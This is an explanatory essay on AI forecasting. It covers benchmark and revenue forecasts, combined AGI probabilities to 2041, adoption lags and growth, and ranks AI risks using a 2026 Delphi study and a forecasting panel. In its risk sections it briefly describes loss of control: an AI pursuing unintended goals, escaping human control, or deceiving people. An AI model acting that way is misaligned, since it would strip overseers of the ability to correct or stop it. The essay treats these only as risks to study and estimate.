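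AI revenue can grow quickly without visibly changing the overall economy. The world produces more than $100 trillion of goods and services a year, so AI revenue of $100 billion is less than 0.1% of the total. If revenue kept growing fivefold a year, it would reach $2.5 trillion after two more years, or roughly 2% of the world economy. An industry of that size would almost certainly show up in national statistics.

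### How much to correct each kind of forecast

A reader should raise most forecasts of test scores made by superforecasters and by experts who don't follow the trends closely. The best replacement is usually an extension of the recent trend that treats a rise from 2% to 4% as equal to one from 10% to 20%. Forecasts from people who already extend the trend this way need little correction, and raising them would repeat an adjustment they already include. The last few points on a test may come slowly, as they did on SWE-bench.

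The right correction for an economic forecast depends on what it measures. Even optimists' forecasts of AI companies' revenue have been too low, so revenue forecasts for the next year or two should be raised. When a forecaster predicts that AI will soon eliminate an occupation, the predicted date should be moved later, unless the forecaster explains what will happen to demand and who will do the remaining tasks. There is no good reason yet to raise or lower the economists' modest forecasts of growth.

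Arrival dates are harder to correct. Suppose that in August 2025 someone shared Todd's forecasts for FrontierMath and expected AGI in 2045. A smooth curve through the two forecasts reaches 94% in about spring 2030, so the actual score arrived about three and a half years early. There are at least three ways to adjust the AGI date:

| What the surprise means | New date for AGI |
|---|---|
| Mathematics was never the obstacle | 2045 |
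| One necessary step came early, and the later steps will take as long as before | About 2041 |
| Everything is moving as much faster as FrontierMath did, roughly 4.3 times | About 2030 |

We can't tell from the test result which row is right. If the forecaster chose 2045 because AI can't yet learn on the job or work reliably for months, a high score in mathematics leaves most of the problem unsolved. To justify the last row, we would need to see similar surprises in those abilities, and so far the evidence for them is much weaker.

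It still makes sense to move forecasts somewhat earlier. Fast progress in mathematics and programming makes automated AI research more likely to come soon, which could bring the other abilities forward too. Forecasts made before 2026 that assumed slow progress in those fields, such as the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, should move the most. Someone who has already revised a forecast because of this year's results shouldn't bring it forward again for the same reason. Given the long record of failed dates, forecasts should also cover a wider range, including a real chance that powerful AI arrives well after 2041.

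## Combining the estimates into one forecast up to 2041

Even after corrections for past errors, the published forecasts for 2041 differ widely. The researchers surveyed in 2023 gave about a 39% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2041 and a 13% chance of full automation of labour. The expert panel's answers imply about a 24% chance of its version of AGI, while the AI Futures Project expects most of the necessary steps much sooner. These forecasts are for different events, so their average would not be a forecast of any one of them.

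A combined forecast must be about a single event. This one uses the expert panel's definition of AGI, a system that beats top professionals at nearly all non-physical work, but drops the requirements that the system be on sale and that the panel vote on it.

### When forecasts share their evidence

Sarma and colleagues note that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates. They describe these methods as independent and think the agreement strengthens the evidence, though they add that all the methods have serious limitations. But the methods aren't very independent, because METR's time horizons are an input to both the trend lines and the AI Futures Model, and many people who answer surveys or bet on markets have read about both. One mistake in how METR measures tasks could therefore shift several forecasts in the same direction.

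Suppose a reader starts with a 30% chance of powerful AI by 2041 and then sees three forecasts of early arrival. Each forecast is twice as likely to appear if powerful AI will arrive by 2041 as if it won't. If the three rest on separate evidence, each one doubles the odds, and the reader should end up at 77%. If they all rest on the same data, the second and third add nothing, and the reader should end up at 46%. Real forecasts share some of their evidence, so the right figure lies between the two.

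The agreement between the three methods for dating an Automated Coder made Kokotajlo slightly more confident, but the AI Futures Project admits in a footnote that its forecasters may have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their views. It adds that Lifland saw the results of the simple uplift model before choosing his own uplift values. In the full model, the three methods differ only in how they estimate the capability an Automated Coder needs, and they all use the same projections of computing power and research to determine when AI reaches it. A chip shortage would therefore make all three dates too early.

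A simple safeguard is to average related forecasts first and then average the groups. Suppose three people who use the same model give 85%, 80% and 75%, and two surveys give 40% and 24%. The average of all five is 61%, but the average of the two group averages is 56%. If a fourth person runs the model and gets 80%, the first average rises to 64%, although it reflects no new information, while the second stays at 56%.

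### A forecast built from three routes

Averaging hides the reasons for the disagreement. A forecaster can instead start from the largest of them, whether today's methods need fundamental additions, and estimate the chance of success in each case. In this example every input is illustrative:

- Present methods suffice, with refinements and more computing power. This has a weight of 0.45, and a 90% chance of producing powerful AI by the end of 2041.
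- Powerful AI needs two additions, with a weight of 0.35.
- It needs three additions, with a weight of 0.20.

For the last two routes, the forecast depends on how fast researchers make discoveries. The simplest assumption is that discoveries arrive at random at a steady average rate, here 0.2 a year, or one every five years. Developers then need three years to scale up the last discovery. The start of 2027 to the end of 2041 is 15 years, which leaves 12 for the discoveries. The expected number in that time, m, is 0.2 × 12 = 2.4, and the standard formulas for random arrivals (the Poisson distribution) give:

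chance of at least two = 1 − e^(−m) × (1 + m) = 69%

chance of at least three = 1 − e^(−m) × (1 + m + m²/2) = 43%

The total is 0.45 × 90% + 0.35 × 69% + 0.20 × 43%, or about 73%. Repeating the calculation for earlier years requires two more guesses: if present methods suffice, they have a 50% chance of producing powerful AI by 2031 and a 75% chance by 2036.

| By the end of | Present methods suffice | Two additions needed | Three additions needed | Combined |
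|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2031 | 50% | 6% | 1% | 25% |
| 2036 | 75% | 41% | 17% | 51% |
| 2041 | 90% | 69% | 43% | 73% |

The forecast has no separate route for a single addition to present methods because including one would hardly change the result for 2041. The chance of at least one discovery in 12 years is 91%, almost the same as the 90% for present methods.

The discovery rate has some basis in history. The transformer dates from 2017 and reasoning training from 2024, so counting both gives two additions in the past ten years, or 0.2 a year. Counting only changes as large as the transformer gives 0.1. Two events are very few for estimating a rate, and the search now involves far more people and computing power. The three years assumed for scaling up match the time from the transformer to GPT-3, though reasoning training spread through the industry in about one year.

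### Which inputs matter most

| Change to the example | Chance by the end of 2041 |
|---|---|
| None | 73% |
| Weight on present methods cut from 0.45 to 0.25 | 67% |
| Five years to scale up instead of three | 68% |
| Discovery rate of 0.1 a year | 55% |
| Rate of 0.1 a year, doubling from 2031 | 68% |
| Rate of 0.2 a year, doubling from 2031 | 88% |

(In the second row, the other two routes share the extra weight in their original proportions.)

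The forecast depends more on the discovery rate than on whether present methods are enough, which is the question people argue about most. Becoming much more doubtful about present methods lowers the forecast by only six percentage points, because there would probably still be time to discover the additions they need. Halving the discovery rate lowers it by 18 points. A forecaster who can't choose between rates of 0.1 and 0.2 could weight them equally, which gives 64%.

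AI could raise the rate by helping with the research, and doubling it from 2031 would offset most of the effect of assuming the slower rate. But the speed-up METR measured at Anthropic was on well-specified tasks, and people still supply most of the important ideas. AI may therefore speed up refinements long before it speeds up fundamental discoveries. The speed-up would also be largest if today's methods came close to working, because AI would then be a better researcher.

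Random arrival is a convenient assumption, but it implies that ten years without a discovery wouldn't change the expected wait for the next one. In practice, a forecaster would start to suspect that the problem was harder than it looked. Discoveries can also come in clusters when one makes the next possible.

A forecaster could get close to the panel's 24% in this example by cutting the weight on present methods to 0.10, raising the weight on three additions to 0.55 and using the slower discovery rate, which together give 27%. That view is coherent, but it requires pessimism about both present methods and the speed of research. The panel's estimate may also be lower partly because of the vote, which this event leaves out.

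### The argument for less than 1%

In 2023 two forecasters entered an Open Philanthropy essay contest, arguing that transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely. They listed ten things that would have to happen, estimated the chance of each assuming the earlier ones had happened, and multiplied the estimates to get 0.4%.

Their milestone is much harder to reach than the one in the three-route example, because AI has to do nearly all human work, including physical work, for less than $25 an hour. The two forecasters said they would have given higher probabilities for an easier definition, and they expected AI to change the world enormously either way.

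The last two columns of the table show how modest disagreements add up. The revised figures are illustrative.

| Step | 2023 estimate | Revised | Reason for the revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 80% | Progress since 2023 |
| AI learns faster than people do | 40% | 85% | Many copies can learn in parallel |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | 60% | The estimate relied on the brain |
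| Companies build cheap, good robots | 60% | 60% | None |
| Chips and electricity scale up | 46% | 75% | Cheap AI needs fewer chips and attracts money |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | 75% | Some delays would end before 2043 |
| AI itself doesn't cause a long delay | 90% | 90% | None |
| War doesn't derail progress | 70% | 90% | Chip production would be larger and more spread out |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% | 97% | A delay is not a permanent stop |
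| Depressions don't derail progress | 95% | 98% | A delay is not a permanent stop |
| All ten | 0.4% | 11% | |

The revised total is about 27 times the original, and close to what the 2023 survey implies for full automation of labour by 2041.

Multiplying the probabilities is mathematically correct if every step is necessary and each probability assumes that all the earlier steps have succeeded. Companies use the same method to predict how many visitors to a website will buy something, and it works because they can measure how many people get from each stage to the next. Nobody can measure how often a war derails AI in worlds where people have already invented AGI and built enough chips for it, so the forecaster has to imagine those worlds.

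Forecasting by multiplying the chances of several steps is difficult because success at the early steps should change the forecaster's view of the later ones. Suppose there are ten steps, each with an 80% chance of success. If they are independent, the chance of all ten is 11%. Now suppose the world is equally likely to be favourable to AI, with a 95% chance at every step, or unfavourable, with a 65% chance. Each step considered alone still has an 80% chance, but the chance of all ten is 31%. After five successes the world is probably favourable, so the sixth step should get 91%, and a forecaster who still uses 80% will underestimate the chance of all ten.

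The two forecasters knew about this problem and tried to avoid it. For instance, they gave 46% for chips and electricity because they were imagining a world on track for AGI, and said their estimate would otherwise have been much lower. But when a critic pointed out that a war over Taiwan would matter less if chip production had already expanded massively, they conceded that their figure for war might be too pessimistic.

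Some of the steps can also be bypassed. The forecast includes a learning step because an AI invented in 2038 would have only a few years to learn every job. The forecasters agreed that this step wouldn't be an obstacle if the algorithms came early. It also matters less if thousands of copies can practise at once and share what they learn, though the forecasters replied that real-world practice is slow and expensive, as self-driving cars have shown.

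The step with the lowest probability, running costs, relied on estimates of how much computation the brain performs. Critics objected that these estimates implied matching human vision would take millions of times more computation than anyone had used, yet AI already matched people on many visual tasks. One of the forecasters accepted that the estimates might be 10 to 100 times too high, but thought correcting them would raise that step's probability by only 10 to 20 percentage points.

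The argument about robots has held up better. Many people would operate a robot remotely for low pay, but companies rarely hire them to do it. This suggests that robot bodies aren't good enough for most manual jobs, however intelligent the operator.

Breaking a forecast into many steps also turns ordinary caution into extreme confidence that the event won't happen. Someone who won't go above 80% on any one step can't get above 11% for all ten steps. The opposite mistake is to list many ways something could happen and add up their chances when some are the same route under another name. The three-route example avoids this because its routes exclude one another and their weights add up to 1. However, its 90% for present methods is a single guess that covers costs, chips and training data, so the ten steps are a useful checklist of what it has to include.

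### Allowing for errors in the model

A calculation can't include the chance that its own structure is wrong, so forecasters usually adjust the result by hand. Brendan Halstead's settings in the AI Futures Model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and cut the figures to 60% and 80%. Both cuts are about 10 percentage points, but the second is more drastic because it roughly doubles the chance that the milestone hasn't arrived, from about 10% to 20%, while the first raises that chance by a third, from 30% to 40%.

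One way to get the same result is to give the model 80% of the weight and a more cautious forecast the other 20%. A cautious forecast of 20% by 2030 and 40% by 2035 reproduces both of Halstead's cuts. In the three-route example, the panel's 24% by 2041 can play this part, with guesses of 5% by 2031 and 15% by 2036:

| By the end of | Three-route example | After allowing for model error |
|---|---|---|
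| 2031 | 25% | 21% |
| 2036 | 51% | 44% |
| 2041 | 73% | 63% |

Lifland has some evidence that this kind of correction helps. For the earlier *AI 2027* model, he chose a later median than the model gave, to allow for unknown problems, and he now thinks his own date was more accurate. He made a smaller correction this time because the new model has had more testing.

Unknown problems can make a forecast too late as well as too early. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes how Cotra's model gave a date that now looks too late. Lifland corrects the AI Futures Model in both directions. He delays the Automated Coder but shortens the time from there to later milestones, because the model leaves out AI's help with designing and making chips. Cutting ten points therefore means judging that the omitted obstacles outweigh the omitted factors that would speed progress. A forecaster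 who thinks they balance should widen the range of dates without moving the middle.

### Pauses, regulation, war and falling investment

The three-route example, like the AI Futures Project's dates, has so far mostly left out slowdowns. A real forecast has to allow for deliberate and accidental delays.

A delay of five years moves every date in the forecast back by five years, so the chance by 2041 falls to what it would otherwise have been by 2036. These weights are illustrative too:

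| Total delay | Weight | Chance by the end of 2041 |
|---|---|---|
| None or very short | 0.60 | 63% |
| Five years | 0.25 | 44% |
| Ten years | 0.15 | 21% |
| Combined | | 52% |

The deduction would be much larger using the ten-step argument's figures for regulation, war and depression, which multiply to 47% and would cut 63% to about 30%. But this calculation assumes that every disruption rules out success before the deadline, and a country that paused frontier training in 2029 might resume it in 2031.

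A delay could last five years only if it affected nearly everyone. A company that stops for a few months will lose ground to competitors without changing the date much. A war over Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, could set back the whole industry until new factories opened elsewhere. A treaty between the United States and China that limited computing power for training and research could also set back the whole industry, if both governments could check compliance.

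A fall in investment would delay powerful AI most if it depended on ever larger data centres. One critic of the ten-step argument found no effect of past financial crises on patent applications or the size of AI models. However, AI research was cheap during most of those crises. Developers now spend enormous sums on chips, so a loss of confidence among lenders could cause a longer delay, though revenue from customers would pay for some of the work.

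The chance of a delay also depends on how fast AI is improving. Governments are more likely to intervene if AI has begun to replace workers or cause serious accidents, which would happen soonest if present methods are enough. Regulation is therefore most likely on the route with the highest chance of success, although powerful AI may arrive on that route before a law can pass. The table includes neither effect, and it counts some delays twice because the panel's members presumably allowed for politics in their answers.

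### How long adoption takes

The 52% is the chance that powerful AI exists, perhaps only inside a single company. Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that its effects on society will take far longer. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* quotes their claim that transformative impacts "will be slow (on the timescale of decades)". In their view, each stage between an invention and its effects on society has its own speed limit.

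Electrification is the standard precedent for the delay between a new technology and its effect on productivity. *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats* summarises the economist Paul David's research on it. In 1899, nearly two decades after the first central power stations opened, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and only 3% of homes had electric light. Electricity took about forty years to supply half of factory power. The large productivity gains came in the 1920s, after many factories had adopted separate motors. Older factories had run all their machines from one engine through shafts and belts, so owners had to redesign the building to get the full benefit.

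AI may spread faster, because a business can start using it without rewiring anything. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that smartphones, search engines and social media, which spread in years rather than decades, are better comparisons. An IMF article (2025) takes a middle position, arguing from the history of computers and the internet that AI will probably affect productivity faster than earlier general-purpose technologies did, though perhaps without the spectacular growth that enthusiasts predict.

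The two sides also read the usage figures differently. Narayanan and Kapoor report that about 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. *AI is Not Normal Technology* quotes these figures and replies that surveys of adults leave out AI that runs inside companies' own software and probably miss the heaviest users. Since then, the share of work tasks done with AI's help (5.7% by the end of 2025) and AI companies' revenue have both grown faster than forecasters generally expected, but neither measures how much companies have reorganised.

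Software engineering is the best test so far, because AI is very good at it and few regulations limit its use. The newsletter AI as Normal Technology calls adoption there "exceptionally rapid". But Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) point out in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* that mass layoffs haven't followed. They divide knowledge work into deciding what to do, executing it and delivering the result. AI speeds up execution, but they think better AI alone won't be enough to automate the other two.

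The case supports part of each argument. It shows that a profession can adopt AI within a few years, which weakens the comparison with factory motors, and that fast adoption can leave most people employed. The remaining dispute is whether deciding and delivering are skills, which an AI that beat top professionals would have by definition, or responsibilities that customers and courts will want a person to hold. If they are skills, present systems lack them, so the record up to mid-2026 is little guide to what powerful AI would do to jobs.

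### Growth under rapid progress

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the source of the modest growth forecasts mentioned earlier, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) tried to separate beliefs about AI's abilities from beliefs about its effects. Respondents forecast the American economy first as they expected it to develop, and then assuming slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030.

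The rapid scenario is an extreme one in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and does years of research in months or days, all as cheaply and reliably as people. The scenario describes only what AI can do, so respondents had to judge how quickly businesses would use it.

| | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Yearly growth, without assuming a scenario | 2.5% |
| Yearly growth under rapid progress, all experts | About 4% |
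| Yearly growth under rapid progress, economists only | 3.5% |
| Share of adults working or seeking work in 2050 under rapid progress | 55%, down from 62% today |

Experts attributed about half of the fall in the last row, or roughly 10 million lost jobs, to AI. Twenty years of growth at 4% instead of 2.5% would make the economy about a third larger, which would be excellent but hardly a new industrial revolution.

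The economists who expected little change cited slow adoption, an ageing population, shortages of infrastructure and the history of earlier technologies. Bottlenecks can hold back growth even when AI is very capable. If AI makes software and legal advice almost free, people spend a larger share of their money on things it can't make cheaply, such as land and personal care, and the whole economy can grow only a little faster than the supply of those things.

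Other economists doubt that such limits would hold. Karger and colleagues describe models in which AI automates both production and research, so that better ideas and more capital speed each other up. Another analysis they review gives roughly even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if AI can broadly replace human labour. A growth rate of 4% is hard to reconcile with AI that does years of research in days, unless businesses and regulators are very slow to use the results. The respondents may have anchored on familiar growth rates, but they may also know more than AI researchers about how slowly an economy changes.

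Early evidence from employment is inconclusive. One study in their review found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen 13% relative to other workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. Researchers in Denmark found a similar decline, but it was not strongly linked to whether firms had adopted AI.

Karger and colleagues also found that experts disagree about the long-run economy mostly because they have different beliefs about how highly capable AI would affect it, not about how soon it will arrive. Even a perfect forecast of when powerful AI will arrive would therefore leave most of that disagreement unresolved.

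After the allowance for delays, the example gives a 13% chance that powerful AI arrives by the end of 2031, 32% by 2036 and 52% by 2041. The table roughly estimates the chance that AI also does half of all knowledge work by the end of 2041, and shows how much that chance depends on the assumed lag between arrival and adoption. The calculation assumes that powerful AI arrives in the middle of a five-year period, which leaves 12.5, 7.5 or 2.5 years for adoption.

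| Time from powerful AI to AI doing half of knowledge work | Chance by the end of 2041 |
|---|---|
| About 40 years, as with factory motors | Close to 0% |
| 25% chance of under 3 years and 50% of under 10 | 19% |
| 25% chance within 2.5 years, 70% within 7.5 and 90% within 12.5 | 30% |

The middle row uses Astral Codex Ten's estimates of the diffusion gap, extended to a 55% chance within 12.5 years. The last row is an illustrative guess at what would happen if other office workers adopted AI as readily as software engineers have. The first row may be too pessimistic even if you accept the comparison with electricity, because businesses have already begun adapting to weaker AI before powerful AI appears.

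All three figures are below the expert panel's 35% estimate for a change at least as large as the shift to agriculture by 2040. AI could bring about such a change without doing half of all knowledge work.

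## Weighing different AI risks against each other

Governments and charities need more than a forecast of when powerful AI will arrive to decide which of its dangers to work on first. AI-assisted fraud already costs people money every day. Nobody has yet permanently lost control of an AI system, but if that happened, people might not be able to recover. A general overview of AI risks has to compare harms people can count with harms they can only estimate.

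### The kinds of risk

Some harms come from deliberate misuse, such as using AI to break into a bank or design a virus. Others come from malfunctions, which can happen without anyone intending harm. An AI system might give a patient the wrong diagnosis or, in the extreme case called loss of control, pursue a goal that its developers never intended, without their being able to stop it. Harm can also come from how companies, governments and markets behave, even if every system works as designed. Rival companies may skip safety tests to release a product first, the owners of the best systems may gain too much power, and many workers may lose their jobs.

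One incident can fit more than one of these descriptions. Suppose an AI agent shuts down a hospital's network. This is misuse if a criminal told it to, and a malfunction if the hospital was using it to test the network's defences. If the developer released the agent untested to beat a rival, competition is also part of the cause.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside, sorted possible disasters into four causes: malicious use, the AI race, organisational risks (accidents, leaks and thefts at careless laboratories) and rogue AIs. It was published when most people knew AI as a chatbot, so much of what it described was still speculation.

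The most official current overview of AI risks is the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). More than 100 experts contributed, and 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated an adviser. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the report groups risks into three categories: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks (broader harms to society from widespread use). IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* lists the risks in each category.

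| Danger | 2023 overview | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| A terrorist uses AI to make a pathogen | Malicious use | Malicious use |
| An AI system escapes human control | Rogue AIs | Malfunctions |
| A chatbot gives bad medical advice | Left out, as it is no catastrophe | Malfunctions |
| AI puts millions out of work | The AI race | Systemic risks |
| Rival developers skip safety tests | The AI race | No heading of its own |
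| A careless laboratory leaks a dangerous model | Organisational risks | No heading of its own |

The 2023 scheme is more useful for deciding whose behaviour has to change, because it treats races and careless organisations as dangers. The 2026 scheme can also include ordinary harms. The Australian government's summary, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026*, stresses the growing evidence that AI is already causing real-world harm. It also notes that the report it summarises makes no specific policy recommendations, so readers need another method for deciding which risks to put first.

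### What to compare

Eight criteria cover most of what matters. The table applies them to two very different risks, and the entries are rough judgements.

| Criterion | AI-assisted fraud | Loss of control of an advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | Certain, since it is happening | Experts' estimates differ enormously |
| Severity | Usually limited for each victim, large in total | Possibly human extinction |
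| Timing | Now | Depends on when much more capable AI arrives |
| Reversibility | Banks can refund some of the money | Possibly none |
| Who is exposed | People and firms that criminals can reach | Everyone, including people who never use AI |
| Residual risk | Considerable, since criminals adapt | Unknown |
| How much extra effort helps | Measurable from losses before and after | Hard to measure before a disaster |
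| Strength of evidence | Crime statistics | Experiments and arguments, with no disaster to study |

Residual risk, the risk that remains after feasible safeguards are in place, is easy to confuse with how much extra effort would help. Suppose one risk is expected to cause 200,000 deaths and another 20,000. If $100 million could cut either the larger risk by 1% or the smaller one by 20%, it would save 2,000 lives if spent on the larger risk and 4,000 if spent on the smaller. The money should go to the smaller risk, even though the larger one will still be larger afterwards.

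The usual way to combine probability and severity is expected harm:

expected harm = p₁ × h₁ + p₂ × h₂ + …

Each p is the probability of one possible outcome, and each h is the size of its harm. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) notes that ISO 31000, an international standard for managing risk, recommends ranking risks by impact weighted by likelihood and dividing effort among them in proportion.

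Multiplying the probability of a harm by its size works well for house fires and badly for rare, extreme outcomes. Suppose one danger has a 20% chance of killing 10,000 people, which is an expected harm of 2,000 deaths. Another has a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing 800 million, roughly a tenth of humanity. Its expected harm is 800,000 deaths, 400 times as much. But if its true chance is one in a million, its expected harm is only 800 deaths, less than that of the first danger. Forecasters have no record of similar disasters they could use to determine which of these chances is right.

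An average is also less meaningful when a loss is permanent, because humanity can't average extinction over many attempts the way an insurer averages its losses over thousands of houses. The formula also puts no limit on how much an imagined disaster can count, so a large enough one can justify spending everything on preventing it, however unlikely it is. A common compromise is to set a maximum tolerable probability for the worst outcomes and rank everything else by expected harm. This stops a very large imagined harm from dominating the ranking, but someone still has to estimate whether the probability of each worst outcome is above the limit.

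### The Delphi study

Saeri and colleagues made the most systematic attempt so far to compare AI risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. They recruited 272 AI risk specialists from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds, in September, October and November 2025. They published the results in June 2026.

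The 24 risks came from a database at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that condenses 1,725 risks from 74 earlier lists. For each risk in their own field, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm that it might cause over the five years to 2030. They did this once for a scenario with no new safeguards aimed at AI ("business as usual") and again for one with reasonable, cost-effective efforts by companies and governments ("pragmatic mitigations").

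The severity scale covers ten types of harm, including these three:

| Level | Deaths | Financial loss | Democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | None | Under $10,000 | Slight irregularities at most |
| 2. Minor | None, but serious injuries | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
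| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse or permanent authoritarian rule |

The levels are so wide that a disaster that kills 200 people and one that kills 900,000 both count as severe. There are also gaps between levels, so a loss of $50 billion fits none of them. The scale also matches different types of harm poorly, and Saeri and colleagues concede that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. Because the scale doesn't cover harm to AI systems themselves, the researchers left AI welfare, one of the 24 risks, out of their main charts and warned against reading its low scores as a sign that it doesn't matter.

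Without new safeguards, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. With pragmatic safeguards, five stayed above 10% and all 24 stayed at 5% or more.

### Three ways to rank the same risks

The table below shows eight of the risks. Most of the figures come from Saeri and colleagues, but the 17% for environmental harm and the 7% for false information come from a trade-press article, PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030*.

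| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance with pragmatic safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 7% |
| Environmental harm | Outside the top five | 17% | 12% |
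| AI misalignment | Outside the top five | About 17% | 9% |
| Inequality and unemployment | Outside the top five | — | 11% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers AI that could cause mass harm through misuse or by accident, for example by deceiving people or hacking. "Competitive dynamics" is the race to build and release AI. "Misalignment" means that an AI pursues goals that conflict with people's goals.

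MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* defines mean severity as the sum of each level's number multiplied by its probability. Dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics both score 3.49, but catastrophe contributes more to the score for dangerous capabilities (5 × 0.215 = 1.08 points) than to the score for competitive dynamics (5 × 0.166 = 0.83 points). The totals match because the other outcomes of competitive dynamics are slightly worse, with an average level of 3.19 compared with 3.08 for dangerous capabilities.

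Whether that should count as a tie depends on how much worse a catastrophe is than a severe harm. Mean severity treats the step from severe to catastrophic as equal to the step from minor to substantial, but in money the steps are far from equal. If we assume, for illustration, a typical loss from the middle of each range, such as $1 billion for severe and $1 trillion for catastrophic, the expected loss is about $215 billion for dangerous capabilities and $166 billion for competitive dynamics. The first is nearly 30% higher. All the levels below catastrophic together add less than $1 billion to either figure, so the ranking is almost exactly a ranking by the chance of catastrophe.

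In that ranking, power centralisation rises to third among the original top five and competition falls to fourth. Environmental harm and misalignment, which are outside the top five by mean severity, are about level with competition.

The order changes again with safeguards. Environmental harm joins dangerous capabilities and weapons at 12%, and inequality joins power centralisation at 11%. Competition falls to 7%, not far above the lowest figure for any risk. Safeguards cut its chance of catastrophe by 58%, the largest proportional reduction in the table, compared with 44% for dangerous capabilities and 29% for environmental harm. Effort might therefore achieve the most on competition, even though it would rank near the bottom of the dangers that remain.

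That second reading is weak. Saeri and colleagues described the safeguards only briefly, so each expert may have imagined different policies. They also didn't ask the experts which measures would work or what they would cost. A larger fall may also just reflect a higher starting point. For competition, an expert who assumes that governments and companies make a reasonable effort may have assumed away much of the problem, because a race stops them from making that effort.

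The gaps between the risks are also small compared with the uncertainty. For example, the 95% intervals for dangerous capabilities (16.9% to 26.4%) and competition (12.0% to 21.6%) overlap. Different specialists rated each risk, with as few as 34 for environmental harm. People who choose to study a danger may also worry about it more than others would. The data support a rough division into upper and lower groups better than an exact order.

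Saeri and colleagues also asked everyone to name up to three top concerns from the full list. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, but only 26.8% of the experts chose it. If the experts had each picked three risks at random, about 12.5% of them would have chosen any given risk. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth as a top concern but twentieth by severity, which suggests that the experts care about some harms that the severity scale doesn't capture well.

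These percentages can't be added together, because the risks overlap and affect one another. An AI that helped someone make a bioweapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, and an AI race is dangerous mainly because it makes other disasters more likely. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. But if the listed risks were largely the same few disasters under different names, the overall chance could be little more than 21.5%, the highest single figure. The researchers didn't estimate the overall chance, and MIT FutureTech's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) says the figures should not be combined into one.

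### A check against the forecasting panel

The panel that made the spring 2026 AGI forecasts then answered questions about harm between 19 May and 10 June. The main event in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* is an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave it a 62% chance by the end of 2050, the median superforecaster 70%, and the public 35%.

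If such an event does happen, both experts and superforecasters see a 50% chance that it comes by 2035. They also gave a one-in-four chance for 2031. Assuming that this figure has the same condition attached, the experts' answers imply:

chance by 2031 = 62% × 25% = about 16%

chance by 2035 = 62% × 50% = 31%

As with the AGI forecasts, multiplying medians gives only an approximate result. The panel sees about a 16% chance that AI causes a disaster of any kind with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The Delphi experts gave a higher chance, 21.5%, to a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities alone, with a threshold of a million deaths and a slightly earlier deadline. But a single AI-driven event that killed a million people would also meet the panel's threshold, so it can't be more likely than the disaster the panel was forecasting.

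Much of the gap arises because an outcome can count as a catastrophe on the Delphi scale without deaths or financial losses. A worldwide loss of privacy would qualify, as would a world where people could no longer tell what was true. According to MIT FutureTech's notes on the survey, experts who expected several of the ten types of harm had to use the highest level that any one type reached, so one type at level five was enough for a level-five rating.

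Damage can also build up without any single event. The Delphi question covers all the harm a risk causes over five years, so millions of small losses may add up to a catastrophe. If AI cost two million people a year's pay of $50,000 each, the total would be $100 billion. That level of loss counts as "economic collapse" on the scale, although it is only about 0.1% of what the world produces in a year. Cybercrime could pass the same mark. The panel's median expert expects Americans to report losses of $25 billion in 2026 and $35 billion in 2028 even if AI progresses slowly, which would bring the running total above $100 billion during 2029. AI would cause only part of those losses.

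In a comment on Slattery's *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026), Vasco Grilo asked how different the answers would have been if the questions had covered all sources of risk instead of only AI. Similar answers might mean that AI had simply become associated with existing dangers because people are building it into everything. The study had no comparison without AI, so this can't be determined from its results.

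The choice of experts probably matters too. Some nominated themselves, and 20% of the 826 people the researchers invited through trackable channels took part. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists in AI risk may be more concerned than other experts and have no proven record of forecasting. But experts aren't always more alarmed than forecasters, since the panel's superforecasters gave the harm event a higher chance than its experts did.

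The Delphi figures are also means, whereas the panel's are medians. A worried minority can raise a mean more easily than a median, which matters because the Delphi experts disagreed most about how likely the worst outcomes were.

Finally, the panel's forecast accounts for whatever safeguards it expects people to add, so the fairer comparison is with the Delphi figures that assume pragmatic safeguards. None of those exceeds 12%, which is below the panel's 16% but still high for one category out of 24.

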